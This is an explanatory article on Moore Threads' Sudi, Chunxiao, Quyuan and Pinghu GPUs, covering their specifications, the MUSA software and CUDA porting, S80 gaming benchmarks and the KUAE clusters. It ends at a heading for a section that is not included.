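# Moore Threads' GPU generations: Sudi, Chunxiao, Quyuan and Pinghu

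## The four chips, their products and the architecture they share

Moore Threads (摩尔线程) is a Beijing company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform thousands of calculations in parallel. GPUs were first built to draw images and now also do much of the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. Zhang Jianzhong founded the company in 2020 after fourteen years at Nvidia, where he was a global vice-president and ran the Greater China business. Moore Threads is fabless, meaning that it pays other firms to manufacture, package and test its chips. It had 1,122 employees in June 2025, 873 of them in research and development, and its shares began trading on Shanghai's STAR Market on 5 December 2025. Between 2021 and 2024 it completed four generations of GPU: Sudi (苏堤), Chunxiao (春晓), Quyuan (曲院) and Pinghu (平湖). Each name refers to both the chip and its architecture.

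The main source on these chips is Moore Threads' listing prospectus of 28 November 2025, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书*. An issuer is legally liable for false statements in a prospectus, so the document is good evidence for what the company sells and which chip each product uses. It is much weaker evidence for speed, because the technical figures are the company's own, most of them are design maximums, and the company chose which rival products to compare itself with. Moore Threads also marks Pinghu's memory bandwidth "not disclosed" and leaves the S5000, its Pinghu card, out of the main table of card specifications.

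Moore Threads sells its GPUs on cards, which are circuit boards that add memory and cooling. Every card name begins with MTT. The larger cards go into servers, and the servers into clusters, which the company sells under the name KUAE (夸娥).

| Chip | Year in the prospectus | Desktop and workstation cards | Server cards | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudi | 2021 | S10, S30, S50, X100 | S1000, S2000 | none |
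| Chunxiao | 2022 | S70, S80, X300 | S3000 | none |
| Quyuan | 2023 | none | S4000 | KUAE1 |
| Pinghu | 2024 | none | S5000 | KUAE2 |

The table lists no desktop products after Chunxiao, and most of the revenue comes from the products in its lower half. From 2022 to June 2025, according to Moore Threads, AI computing products brought in 1.001 billion yuan, compared with 220 million for professional graphics products and 76 million for desktop products. Outside the four generations, the company also sells Changjiang (长江), a chip for laptops and robots that combines a MUSA GPU with a general-purpose processor.

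The MTT S60, an early card, is missing from the prospectus's product tables. Launch material from 2022, reproduced in Geeks3D's *New Chinese GPU maker Moore Threads Unveils the MTT S60 Graphics Card*, puts it on the Sudi chip, with 2,048 cores and 8 GB of memory. Tom's Hardware's *China's First Domestic GPU Announced With 1080p League of Legends Demo* gives the same specifications. However, Chen and Li (2025), in *电子行业周报*, a stockbroker's review of the draft prospectus, name the S50 as the desktop card from that launch. The S50 has the same core count and amount of memory, so the company may have renamed the S60, but these accounts don't establish whether it did.

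Moore Threads' column for "successful tape-out/release" combines two events that can be many months apart. Tape-out is when a designer sends a finished design to the factory for its first chips, and release is when the product goes public. In the timeline that Chen and Li compiled, the company announced a working first GPU in November 2021 but did not launch Sudi until March 2022, so Sudi's "2021" has to be the tape-out. Chunxiao's launch in November 2022 and Quyuan's in September 2023 match the column under either reading. The timeline lists no launch for Pinghu. The closest date is the end of 2024, when, by the company's account, it introduced the KUAE2 cluster.

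### Specifications and peak arithmetic

A shader core is a small general-purpose arithmetic unit, and a tensor core is a larger unit that does only the matrix multiplication on which AI models spend most of their time. PCIe is the connection between a card and its host computer. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which GPUs exchange data directly with one another. Moore Threads gives these figures for the chips:

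| | Sudi | Chunxiao | Quyuan | Pinghu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum clock | 1.4 GHz | 1.9 GHz | 1.6 GHz | 2.0 GHz |
| Shader cores | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Tensor cores | 16 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
| Maximum memory | 16 GB | 32 GB | 48 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 136 GB/s | 448 GB/s | 768 GB/s | not disclosed |
| PCIe version | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Interconnect bandwidth | not applicable | not applicable | 240 GB/s | 800 GB/s |

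The usual headline number for a GPU is its peak rate in FP32, the 32-bit number format of ordinary graphics and scientific work. It follows directly from the table:

peak FP32 = shader cores × 2 × clock

The factor of 2 appears because a core can multiply two numbers and add a third in one clock cycle, which the industry counts as two operations. If the clock speed is in gigahertz, the result is in billions of operations a second, and dividing it by 1,000 gives trillions of operations a second, or TFLOPS.

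- Sudi: 2,048 × 2 × 1.4 = 5,734, or about 5.7 TFLOPS
- Chunxiao: 4,096 × 2 × 1.9 = 15,565, or about 15.6 TFLOPS
- Quyuan: 8,192 × 2 × 1.6 = 26,214, or about 26.2 TFLOPS
- Pinghu: 8,192 × 2 × 2.0 = 32,768, or about 32.8 TFLOPS

Pinghu has no more shader cores than Quyuan, so its 25% gain in FP32 throughput comes entirely from a higher clock speed. The larger changes are in the tensor cores, which quadruple in number, and the interconnect, which becomes more than three times as fast. Sudi and Chunxiao have one tensor core for every 128 shader cores, Quyuan has one for every 64, and Pinghu has one for every 16.

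The cards on sale perform slightly below these peaks. Moore Threads rates the S80, a Chunxiao card, at 14.7 TFLOPS, the S4000 at 25 and the S5000 at 32. By the formula, these ratings imply clocks of about 1.79, 1.53 and 1.95 GHz, each 50 to 110 MHz below the chip's maximum. The company does not explain the difference, but variation between chips is a likely cause. According to its account of manufacturing, chips made to the same design by the same process can differ by as much as 100 MHz, and testing firms sort them into grades. A card sold in volume needs a clock that ordinary chips can reach. Power probably matters too. The S3000 has the same 4,096 cores as the S80 but a limit of 300 watts instead of 255, and it reaches 15.5 TFLOPS.

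Grading also explains the odd figures for the S70, further down the range. It has 28 of Chunxiao's 32 tensor cores and 392 of its 448 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Both are seven-eighths of the full figure, as expected of a chip sold with a defective or disabled portion. The prospectus lists 3,548 shader cores for the S70, probably a transposition of 3,584, which is seven-eighths of Chunxiao's 4,096. The S2000 has 4,096 cores, 32 GB of memory and 272 GB/s of bandwidth, exactly double the Sudi figures. Since Moore Threads mentions dual-chip cards among its designs, the S2000 almost certainly carries two Sudi chips.

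A peak figure also assumes that the cores never wait for data. At full speed Quyuan performs 26.2 trillion operations a second, while its memory delivers 768 billion bytes a second. A program therefore has to do about 34 operations for each byte it fetches, or about 137 for each 32-bit number, before arithmetic rather than memory limits its speed. Multiplying large matrices reuses each number often enough to reach that ratio, but adding two long lists does so few operations per number that most of the 8,192 cores would sit idle.

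### How a program runs on MUSA

All four generations share a system called MUSA, which comprises the chip architecture, instruction set, programming model, runtime libraries and drivers. Moore Threads does not sell it separately, and its definition has hardly changed since the 2022 launch material that Geeks3D reproduced. The *MCC User Manual*, the guide to Moore Threads' compiler, uses the name more narrowly for "a CUDA-like programming language". CUDA is Nvidia's equivalent of MUSA. It has been on the market since 2006, and most AI software is written for it.

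*摩尔线程 国产显卡 MUSA 并行编程 学习笔记* (2024), a developer's study notes, shows how the layers fit together through a small program that multiplies two matrices. The programmer writes a C++ function, known as a kernel, and launches it across a grid of parallel threads, which divide the calculation among them. Other calls wait for the GPU to finish and release its memory. The code looks like CUDA, including the triple angle brackets around the grid dimensions, except that function names begin with "musa" instead of "cuda".

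The compiler, MCC, then turns this text into machine code. MCC is built on LLVM, an open-source compiler framework. Moore Threads' *C++ 语言支持* gives the version as LLVM 14 and lists full support for C++ up to the 2017 standard and partial support for the 2020 standard. LLVM translates source code into an intermediate form that isn't specific to any chip, and the company's own part of the compiler converts that form into the MUSA instruction set. According to Moore Threads, the front end also accepts CUDA kernels and the standard SPIR-V format for graphics programs, so AI and graphics code go through the same compiler.

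When the program runs, the runtime library and the driver send the machine code and its data to the GPU, where a task scheduler assigns the work to hardware units. Moore Threads describes a single scheduler for the whole chip, which allocates units by task type, priority and availability. It allocates tensor cores and shader cores first for AI training, and fixed-function graphics hardware and shader cores for a game. The shader cores execute one instruction across many threads at a time, each thread on its own data. Shared caches and an on-chip network move the data between units.

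Moore Threads calls its chips "full-function GPUs" and divides each into four engines: AI acceleration, graphics rendering, physical simulation with scientific computing, and video encoding and decoding. Sudi already had all four. The engines are better understood as uses of the chip than as separate blocks of silicon, because the shader cores serve several of them. AI has its tensor cores, graphics its raster and texture units, and video its codec hardware, but the specification table lists no unit specific to physics, which presumably runs on the shader cores. The company kept the graphics hardware when it turned to AI. Pinghu has 512 raster units and 512 texture units, the same as Quyuan and twice as many as Chunxiao.

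Moore Threads' definition of "full-function" also calls for one chip to handle the whole range of number formats, from 64-bit down to the 8-bit FP8 that recent AI models use. Read strictly, the definition fits only Pinghu, the fourth generation and the only one with FP8. The company's card table lists FP8 as "NA" for every Sudi, Chunxiao and Quyuan card. For the Sudi and Chunxiao cards, it also lists "NA" for TF32 and BF16, two formats common in AI training.

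Portability between generations poses a similar difficulty. Moore Threads states that the same code can run on its different GPUs. This may well be true of plain kernels, but AI programs depend on libraries, which differ in how many older generations they support. The company's matrix library, *MUTLASS*, requires Quyuan or later. Moore Threads' *Ubuntu/Debian MUSA SDK 安装使用说明* (2025), the installation guide for one release of its development kit, lists only one card, the S5000, and two exact versions of the Linux kernel.

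### CUDA compatibility and the cost of porting

A new GPU is of little use to a laboratory whose software calls CUDA, so Moore Threads has put much of its effort into making the switch easy. Its development kit mirrors Nvidia's piece by piece. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moore Threads polishes homegrown CUDA alternative* lists a compiler, runtime libraries, specialised mathematical libraries, debuggers and profilers. According to the compiler manual, compatibility is with CUDA 11.4, which Nvidia released in 2021, and MUSA code compiles only on Linux.

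Moore Threads released MUSIFY in May 2023 to convert programs written directly in CUDA. *Musify工具的安装和使用*, a guide to the tool, explains that MUSIFY rewrites CUDA source files using a table that maps CUDA function names to MUSA ones. The user then compiles and runs the new files. The table also works from MUSA back to CUDA. This method is quick and easy to inspect, but it cannot supply library functions that MUSA lacks or retune code written for the caches and core counts of an Nvidia chip.

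Most AI developers never write CUDA themselves. They work in PyTorch, a Python framework that calls the GPU for them. Moore Threads maintains a PyTorch extension, *torch_musa*, that lets developers run a program on its cards by changing the device name from "cuda" to "musa". That name can occur in hundreds of places in a large project, so another Moore Threads package, *torchada*, intercepts the CUDA calls while the program runs and redirects them.

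In its prospectus, Moore Threads claims that its programming model cuts the work of porting code between platforms by 90% while keeping hardware utilisation above 90%. It gives no baseline, list of projects or definition of "work". Developers report mixed results, and they say fairly consistently that the code is often easy to change but everything around it is often hard to get working.

In December 2025 the maintainers of LightX2V, a package for running video-generation models, accepted a Moore Threads port that consisted of only three commits. In *Support MThreads (MUSA) GPU*, however, yeahdongcn (2025) warned that users would need the newest torch_musa and would have to build one supporting library from source, because its published version did not yet include the necessary changes. The contributor calls those changes "our" work, which suggests someone close to the company. In *摩尔线程S4000国产信创计算卡性能实战*,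 the owner of four S4000 cards got a test of card-to-card communication working by following an Nvidia sample program alongside the MUSA manuals.

Owners of the older cards have had a harder time. GfxSpeak's *Moore Threads comes out* reported in 2022 that the company was promising support for PyTorch and other AI frameworks on the Sudi-based S2000. In *MTT S30 是否支持 torch_musa / PyTorch 加速?*, Sesame2 reports that torch_musa crashed at startup on the S30, another Sudi card, and asks whether the card is supported. The software was running in a container that the company had built for the S80, which may fully explain the crash.

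The S80 has the fullest independent record, in Foleosoft's *Index of /firmware/musa*, a page of notes and modified drivers from 2026. The official drivers install only on Ubuntu and tend to fail on Linux kernels newer than 6.1. Foleosoft altered the driver files to lift the Ubuntu restriction, then made a second version, without graphics, that runs on kernel 6.17. The official container reports failure on first use until the user copies one program into it by hand. ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program, needed only one added line of code to load torchada, along with an older version of a numerical library and a setting that forces 32-bit arithmetic. Someone could therefore report a saving well above 90% by counting only edited lines of code, but not by counting hours of work.

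The second half of the claim, about utilisation, is harder to believe as a general statement. New AI models keep introducing operations that have no tuned library routine, and each needs a kernel that is both fast and correct. In *MusaCoder*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues at Moore Threads (2026) describe the "high manual engineering cost of migrating and optimizing novel operators" as a major challenge for every alternative to CUDA. They trained language models to write the kernels. On KernelBench, a standard set of such tasks, 88.6% of the kernels from their best model were correct, but only 15.0% were both correct and more than 1.1 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch. PyTorch is a demanding baseline because it already calls well-tuned libraries.

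The company does not intend developers to rely on translation forever. Software that only follows CUDA has to wait for Nvidia to act first. At the company's first developer conference, in December 2025, Zhang Jianzhong urged developers to write programs for MUSA from the start (Zhang, 2025, *China's Moore Threads Courts Developers as it Takes Aim at Nvidia*, on the news site TMTPost).

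## Sudi and Chunxiao, the graphics chips of 2021 and 2022

Moore Threads aimed most of its Sudi cards at offices, especially in Chinese government bodies and state-owned firms that are replacing foreign computers with domestic ones. Cards for that market have to work with Chinese processors and operating systems. According to Moore Threads, the S10 and S30 work with processors from Phytium, Hygon, Zhaoxin and Loongson, under the Kylin and UOS operating systems, in PCs from makers such as Lenovo and Inspur. Both cards have 1,024 cores, half as many as a full Sudi chip, with 4 GB of memory and a power limit of 40 watts.

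The S50 uses the whole chip and draws up to 85 watts. Moore Threads sells it for industrial design, mapping and simulation. Tom's Hardware's *New Chinese office GPU can double as a budget 1080p gaming GPU* places its peak of 5.2 TFLOPS between the peaks of Nvidia's GTX 1060 and GTX 1070, which were eight years old at the time. Moore Threads also pitched the nearly identical S60, which has the same 256-bit memory bus, at gamers. In launch material reproduced by Geeks3D, the company promised smooth play in three light games of its own choosing: League of Legends on Windows, and Counter-Strike: Global Offensive and Dota 2 on Chinese versions of Linux.

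The S2000 is a server card with no display output. It renders many users' desktops in a data centre and sends them out as compressed video, so each user needs only a simple terminal. Moore Threads' *Cloud Desktop GPU Virtualization Technology* gives a maximum of 20 desktops per card, but its example of a demanding office uses two cards for 20 desktops. GfxSpeak reported at the launch that the company was also preparing cloud gaming and video services.

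### Why the S2000 probably has two chips

The S2000's doubled core count, memory and bandwidth suggest two Sudi chips, and its tensor cores and peak FP32 fit the same pattern:

| | Sudi chip, maximum | S50 | S2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shader cores | 2,048 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Tensor cores | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Memory | 16 GB | 8 GB | 32 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 136 GB/s | 136 GB/s | 272 GB/s |
| Peak FP32 | 5.7 TFLOPS | 5.2 TFLOPS | 10.4 TFLOPS |
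| Maximum power | not listed | 85 W | 150 W |

The best clue that the S2000 has two Sudi chips is its memory bandwidth of 272 GB/s, twice that of the S60. The S60 gets 136 GB/s from a 256-bit bus, or 4.25 gigabits a second for each data line, which is about the top speed of its low-power LPDDR4X memory. Tom's Hardware also lists a 256-bit bus for the S2000, but each line would then have to run twice as fast, which LPDDR4X cannot do. Two Sudi chips, each with its own 256-bit bus, would give exactly 272 GB/s.

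TechPowerUp's database entry, *Moore Threads MTT S2000*, describes a single processor with 4,096 cores and GDDR6, a faster type of memory. But it also lists the card as unreleased, so it is weak evidence against the company's own figures. The claim that the S2000 has two chips is still an inference from the numbers, though a strong one.

Sudi has no direct link between GPUs, so software would probably treat the two chips as separate processors with 16 GB each. That suits cloud desktops, which can be split between the chips, but an AI model that needs 20 GB would not fit on either.

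### What Chunxiao added

Chunxiao doubled the core count to 4,096 and replaced LPDDR4X with GDDR6. The bus is still 256 bits wide, but each line carries 14 gigabits a second instead of about 4, so bandwidth rose 3.3 times, to 448 GB/s. At the November 2022 launch, Moore Threads claimed gains of up to 3.4 times in DirectX and up to 5 times in OpenGL, the two main interfaces programs use to send drawing instructions to a GPU (Geeks.fyi, 2022). Doubling the cores would not account for gains that large, so they must come partly from memory and software.

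The company describes Chunxiao as the first Chinese full-function GPU to support DirectX 11 and DirectX 12, the versions that most modern Windows games require. Chunxiao also added PCIe 5.0, and the S80 became the first gaming card to have it. Moore Threads' *MTT S80*, the card's datasheet, advertises 128 GB/s of PCIe bandwidth, counting both directions. The faster connection probably does little for games, because a game keeps the data it uses most in the card's own memory, which is several times faster. TechPowerUp doubted that the S80 needed PCIe 5.0.

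The S2000 already supported virtualisation, which lets several users share one GPU, and Chunxiao extended it. According to Moore Threads' product page *MTT S3000*, the server card can be divided into as many as 32 parts. It uses the SR-IOV standard to appear to the host computer as several smaller devices, and each virtual machine communicates directly with one of them. The software can change the size of a share without a restart, or assign several GPUs to one machine. An equal 32-way split would leave each user with 1 GB of memory, 14 GB/s of bandwidth and about 0.5 TFLOPS, which is enough for documents and video but not for 3D design. China Mobile and China Telecom have worked with Moore Threads on cloud PCs of this kind.

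Four cards use Chunxiao:

| | S70 | S80 | X300 | S3000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | games | games | workstations | servers |
| Peak FP32 | 11.5 TFLOPS | 14.7 TFLOPS | 14.7 TFLOPS | 15.5 TFLOPS |
| Peak FP16 | 11.5 TFLOPS | 14.7 TFLOPS | 14.7 TFLOPS | 15.5 TFLOPS |
| Memory | 7 GB | 16 GB | 16 GB | 32 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 392 GB/s | 448 GB/s | 448 GB/s | 448 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 200 W | 255 W | 255 W | 300 W |

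The X300 is a version of the S80 for professional users. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU maker reveals new workstation GPU for the domestic market* found that the two cards have the same hardware, but the X300 supports more kinds of processor and operating system.

These cards are poor at training AI models mainly because their peak speed is the same in FP16 as in FP32. Developers usually train in 16-bit formats because tensor cores handle them several times faster than ordinary cores handle 32-bit numbers. On the later S4000, the peak rises from 25 TFLOPS in FP32 to 98 in FP16. On a Chunxiao card, switching to FP16 halves the space each number takes up but doesn't raise peak speed. The cards run 8-bit integer arithmetic at about four times the FP32 rate, or 59 trillion operations a second on the S80. That helps with running a finished model, but training generally needs more precision. Chunxiao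 also has no direct link between GPUs, so a group of S3000s would have to exchange data over the slower PCIe connection.

### Launch figures and prospectus figures

Several of the company's earlier figures differ from those in the prospectus:

| Card | Launch coverage or product page | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| S60 | 6 TFLOPS | not listed; the similar S50 has 5.2 |
| S2000 | 12 TFLOPS, later 10.6 | 10.4 TFLOPS |
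| S70 | 3,584 cores, 11.2 TFLOPS, 220 W | 3,548 cores, 11.5 TFLOPS, 200 W |
| S80 | 14.4 TFLOPS | 14.7 TFLOPS |
| S3000 | 15.2 TFLOPS, 250 W | 15.5 TFLOPS, 300 W |

For the Chunxiao cards, the small gain in TFLOPS is probably due to rounding. The S80's datasheet gives a clock of 1.8 GHz. At that speed, the formula for peak FP32 gives 14.7 TFLOPS with 4,096 cores, which is the figure in the prospectus, and 14.4 with a round 4,000. The S3000's 15.2 TFLOPS corresponds to 4,000 cores at 1.9 GHz. Moore Threads' *MTT S70*, another datasheet, lists 3,584 cores at 1.6 GHz, which confirms that the prospectus's 3,548 is a misprint. The S70's 11.2 TFLOPS corresponds to 3,500 cores. Rounding cannot explain the changes in power, however, and the S3000's extra 50 watts would matter to anyone filling a rack with the cards.

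Sudi's figures fell for a different reason. The company seems to have announced a clock speed that the cards it later sold did not reach. At launch, the S60 was rated at 6 TFLOPS and 192 billion pixels a second. With the chip's 128 raster units, that pixel rate requires a clock of 1.5 GHz, and 2,000 cores at 1.5 GHz give 6 TFLOPS. The prospectus lists Sudi's maximum as 1.4 GHz, and its ratings for the S50 and S2000 fit 1.3 GHz. The S2000's rating fell 13%, from 12 to 10.4 TFLOPS.

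The prospectus is not consistent about the S80 either. It gives a pixel rate of 486, presumably in billions per second. Chunxiao's 256 raster units reach that figure at the chip's maximum of 1.9 GHz, but only 461 at the S80's 1.8 GHz. The prospectus also lists 32 tensor cores, whereas Notebookcheck's *Moore Threads introduces Chunxiao gaming and datacenter GPUs* reported 128 at launch. The chip was already on sale, so the company may have changed how it counts them.

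### The S80 and Nvidia's RTX 3060

Moore Threads says in its prospectus that the S80's "performance specifications" are comparable to those of the RTX 3060, a mid-range Nvidia gaming card from 2021. This is fair as far as specifications go. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese-Made PCIe 5.0 Gaming GPU Benchmarks Emerge* lists peaks of 12.7 TFLOPS for the RTX 3060 and 16.2 for the faster RTX 3060 Ti. The S80's peak falls between them, and its memory bandwidth equals the 3060 Ti's.

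The S80 was much slower than the RTX 3060 in games. The Chinese site EXPreview compared them soon after the S80's release in November 2022, and Tom's Hardware's *China-Made Moore Thread GPU Can’t Match RTX 3060* reported that the reviewers blamed very poor driver optimisation. *China’s Moore Thread MTT S80 graphics card has been tested* (Rocky, 2022) described a Chinese review from the same month, possibly EXPreview's, that put the S80 roughly level with the much older GTX 1060.

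Other testers were less generous. BullsLab could get only DirectX 9 games to run, although the company advertised DirectX 11. In those games, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moore Threads MTT S80 GPU Lags Behind GT 1030*, the S80 was often half as fast as the GT 1030, an entry-level Nvidia card that uses 30 watts. The Japanese site PC Watch did run DirectX 11 games and compared the S80 with a GTX 1050 Ti, a budget card from 2016. TweakTown's *Moore Threads MTT S80 benchmarked, less than GeForce GTX 1050 Ti performance* published these frame rates, in frames per second:

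| Game | DirectX version | S80 | GTX 1050 Ti | S80 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payday 2 | 9 | 72.6 | 104.3 | 70% |
| Final Fantasy XIV | 11 | 32.8 | 55.5 | 59% |
| Assetto Corsa | 11 | 3.5 | 318.9 | 1% |

The spread between games points to software as the problem. A budget card runs Assetto Corsa at 319 frames a second, so the game cannot require much arithmetic, and the S80's cores must have spent nearly all their time waiting.

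A game sends DirectX calls to the driver, a program on the computer's main processor that translates them into commands for the particular GPU. The driver also compiles the game's shaders, the small programs that calculate the position and colour of everything on screen. If translation is slow, the GPU sits idle between batches of work. If the compiler produces inefficient code, the cores need more instructions for each pixel. A feature that the driver handles badly may fall back on a much slower method or appear wrongly on screen, and PC Watch did see rendering errors. None of these problems affects peak TFLOPS, which is calculated only from the number of cores and their clock speed.

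Drivers may not explain the whole gap. The S80 ran Payday 2 and Final Fantasy XIV tolerably but was still slower, and frame rates alone don't show whether the cause is bad software or hardware that does less work per core. These tests also measured performance in games, so they don't show how close the S80 comes to its peak in plain computation.

The prospectus presents the S80 as a cheap card that retails for around a thousand yuan. Its tables compare the S80 with Nvidia's A16 and RTX 5090 and AMD's RX 9070 XT, but not with the RTX 3060. The RX 9070 XT has 4,096 cores, as the S80 does, but its listed peak is 48.66 TFLOPS.

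### Has the S80 become five times faster?

Moore Threads claims in its prospectus that the performance of the S80 and S70 increased fivefold in two years. Elsewhere in the prospectus, it credits 24 driver releases with making the S80 "several times" faster and compatible with nearly a thousand games and applications. The company doesn't say which games, settings or starting version the fivefold figure is based on.

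Large gains are possible when the starting point is this low. The average gain can also be much higher than the typical one. If nine games each became 50% faster, and a tenth went from 3.5 frames a second to 128 after the company fixed a fault, the average gain would be fivefold, but the owner would notice only a modest change in nine of the ten.

Later tests show some progress, but not enough to compare well with Nvidia. TechInsights' *Moore Threads Chunxiao GPU TSMC N7 FinFET HKMG CMOS Process* notes that the company said its October 2023 driver brought a huge boost. Five months later, the S80 still trailed the graphics built into AMD's ordinary processors, according to T0@st's *Moore Threads Claims 120% Gaming Performance Improvement for MTT S Series GPUs*. The 120% in that title is the largest gain the company claimed across selected games for a later driver, version 290.100.

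DirectX 12 support took even longer. Geeks3D's *Moore Threads MTT S80 Graphics Card Tested (3DMark, FurMark)* (2024) attributes it to driver 270.90, an alpha version that the site tested in October 2024, almost two years after the S80 went on sale. The chip may have had the necessary circuits from the start, but owners could not use them until the software was ready. In the same test, the card drew 116 watts while idle, with its clock stuck at 1.8 GHz, which the tester thought was probably a driver fault. Rocky had reported standby power above 100 watts in November 2022.

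In BullsLab's tests, the S80 ran at half the speed of a GT 1030, a 30-watt card. Even a fivefold gain in every game would make it only two and a half times as fast as the GT 1030, still far behind the RTX 3060. The company's figure may well be accurate for the games it measured, but it mainly reflects how badly the S80 ran at launch.

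## Quyuan and Pinghu, the AI chips of 2023 and 2024

Quyuan was the first Moore Threads chip suited to training large AI models. Training repeats the same cycle many thousands of times. The model predicts the next piece of text, called a token. The software then measures the error, calculates how much each parameter contributed to it, and adjusts them all. This takes about six operations per parameter for each token, nearly all of them in matrix multiplications. The most common method also needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs more than 1,100 GB, so many GPUs have to share it and constantly exchange results.

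Quyuan supplied the two things that Chunxiao lacked for this work: fast 16-bit arithmetic, helped by four times as many tensor cores, and a direct link between GPUs. At 240 GB/s, the link is almost twice as fast as a PCIe 5.0 connection. Moore Threads introduced the Quyuan card, the S4000, at the end of 2023:

| | S3000 (Chunxiao) | S4000 (Quyuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FP32 | 15.5 TFLOPS | 25 TFLOPS |
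| Peak TF32 | not supported | 49 TFLOPS |
| Peak FP16 | 15.5 TFLOPS | 98 TFLOPS |
| Peak BF16 | not supported | 98 TFLOPS |
| Peak INT8 | 62 TOPS | 196 TOPS |
| Memory | 32 GB | 48 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 448 GB/s | 768 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 300 W | 450 W |

TOPS is the equivalent of TFLOPS for whole-number arithmetic. The most important gain for training is in FP16, where the S4000 is more than six times as fast as the S3000. BF16 also matters because it uses 16 bits, like FP16, but covers the same range as FP32, so very large and very small values are less likely to spoil a training run.

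The S4000 was still slow by Nvidia's standards. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has an FP16 peak of 312 TFLOPS, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on training a language model. That is more than three times the S4000's peak, with a slightly lower power limit. Training a 70-billion-parameter model would also fill the memory of at least 24 S4000s before the software stored any intermediate results.

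### What Pinghu changed

Pinghu again quadruples the number of tensor cores. Its 80 GB of memory cuts the minimum number of cards for the 70-billion-parameter model from 24 to 14, which reduces communication between cards. The links between GPUs run at 800 GB/s, so an exchange that takes one second on Quyuan takes 0.3 seconds on Pinghu. Moore Threads also describes a dedicated communication engine that moves data while the cores keep calculating, which hides part of the remaining delay.

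Pinghu also added FP8, an 8-bit number format. An 8-bit number takes up half the space of a 16-bit one, and tensor cores can usually process twice as many per second. But FP8 can represent so few values that small adjustments to a parameter may round to zero, so developers use it for the large multiplications and keep sensitive steps in longer formats. Moore Threads says its FP8 unit can change how many bits it gives to a number's range and how many to its precision.

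Moore Threads claims on its product page, *MTT S5000*, that FP8 speeds up training by more than 30%. That is believable, because if FP8 doubles the speed of multiplications that used to take a little under half of the running time, the whole run becomes about 30% faster. The company's claim in its prospectus that it is keeping pace with Nvidia in FP8 is weaker. Nvidia had FP8 in the H100, announced in 2022, and the prospectus lists two shorter formats, FP6 and FP4, for Nvidia but not for Moore Threads.

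### How fast is the S5000?

The prospectus compares the S5000, the Pinghu card, with its rivals only on FP32 vector speed. It lists 32 TFLOPS for the S5000, 19.5 for the A100, 67 for the H100, 80 for Nvidia's B200 and 163.4 for AMD's MI325X. These figures measure the speed of the shader cores, but AI training runs mostly on the tensor cores, so the comparison can be misleading. For example, the S5000 is only 28% faster than the company's own S4000 in FP32, but probably about five times as fast in FP16.

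That FP16 estimate comes from the number of tensor cores. The S4000's 98 TFLOPS works out at 512 operations per tensor core in each clock cycle. If Pinghu's tensor cores do the same amount of work, then:

peak FP16 = tensor cores × operations per cycle × clock

- S4000: 128 × 512 × 1.5 GHz = about 98 TFLOPS
- S5000: 512 × 512 × 1.95 GHz = about 511 TFLOPS

Two documents from 2026 support the estimate. Moore Threads' *MTT S5000 Prefill-as-a-Service 技术白皮书* (2026), a white paper on running language models, puts the potential revenue of an eight-card server at 646,000 yuan a month, or 161,500 yuan for every thousand TFLOPS. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 4,000 TFLOPS per server, or 500 per card. The white paper does not specify the number format. 0dev's *Moore Threads Adapts MTT S5000 GPU*, a short news summary and a weak source, gives 1,000 TFLOPS of "dense AI compute". Both figures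 agree with the estimate if the S5000 reaches about 500 TFLOPS in FP16 and 1,000 in FP8.

The table compares that estimate with four Nvidia chips. Nvidia made the H20 slower so that it could sell the chip in China under US export rules. The H100's peak comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025) and the B300's from *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describe training runs on those chips. The memory sizes and link speeds for the Nvidia chips are the company's standard specifications.

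| | S4000 | S5000 | A100 | H20 | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FP16 or BF16 (TFLOPS) | 98 | about 500 (estimate) | 312 | 148 | 989 | 2,250 |
| Memory (GB) | 48 | 80 | 80 | 96 | 80 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 0.77 | withheld in prospectus | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.35 | 8 |
| Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | 240 | 800 | 600 | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |

By this estimate, the S5000 is about 1.6 times as fast as the A100 and half as fast as the H100. The FP32 figures give similar ratios for those two chips but make the S5000 look better against newer ones. It reaches 40% of the B200's speed in FP32, but only about 22% of the speed of the B300, a chip of the same Nvidia generation, in 16-bit tensor arithmetic.

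The product page compares performance with "leading international flagship products", and its footnotes define three baselines by their specifications. These specifications match the H100, the H20 and the A100, whose peaks range from 148 to 989 TFLOPS, so a percentage of "flagship" performance depends heavily on which chip is the baseline. For example, Moore Threads claims that the S5000 processes long prompts 2.5 times as fast as a flagship product. Prompt processing depends mainly on arithmetic speed, so the baseline is almost certainly the H20, which has the lowest peak of the three.

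### KUAE1 and KUAE2

Moore Threads builds its clusters from servers with eight GPUs each. According to Wccftech's *Moore Threads Unveils MTT S4000 GPU*, the company intended the first 1,000 S4000s for its first large cluster. KUAE1 connects about 1,000 cards. Their combined FP16 peak is about 98,000 TFLOPS, roughly that of 100 H100s.

KUAE2 is ten times as large and uses Pinghu. The prospectus specifies 10,240 GPUs, 800 TB of GPU memory and 81,920 processor cores. A note to the company's comparison of clusters labels these figures "design performance", so a customer's installation may be smaller.

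GPUs in the same server exchange data at 800 GB/s, but each GPU's connection to the rest of the cluster runs at 400 gigabits a second, or 50 GB/s in each direction. Software therefore has to divide a model carefully, and KUAE supports three kinds of parallelism. Tensor parallelism, which splits single matrix multiplications between GPUs, needs constant communication and works best inside a server. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs different layers of the model, and data parallelism gives each group different training examples. Both need less frequent communication, so they can run between servers.

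The prospectus does not disclose KUAE2's total FP16 and FP8 speeds, though it lists estimates or published figures for rival American clusters. At about 500 TFLOPS per card, 10,240 cards would have an FP16 peak of about 5 million TFLOPS. The company's table gives 100 million TFLOPS for Microsoft's cluster of 100,000 H100s and 200 million for xAI's Colossus, which has 200,000 GPUs.

### Training efficiency

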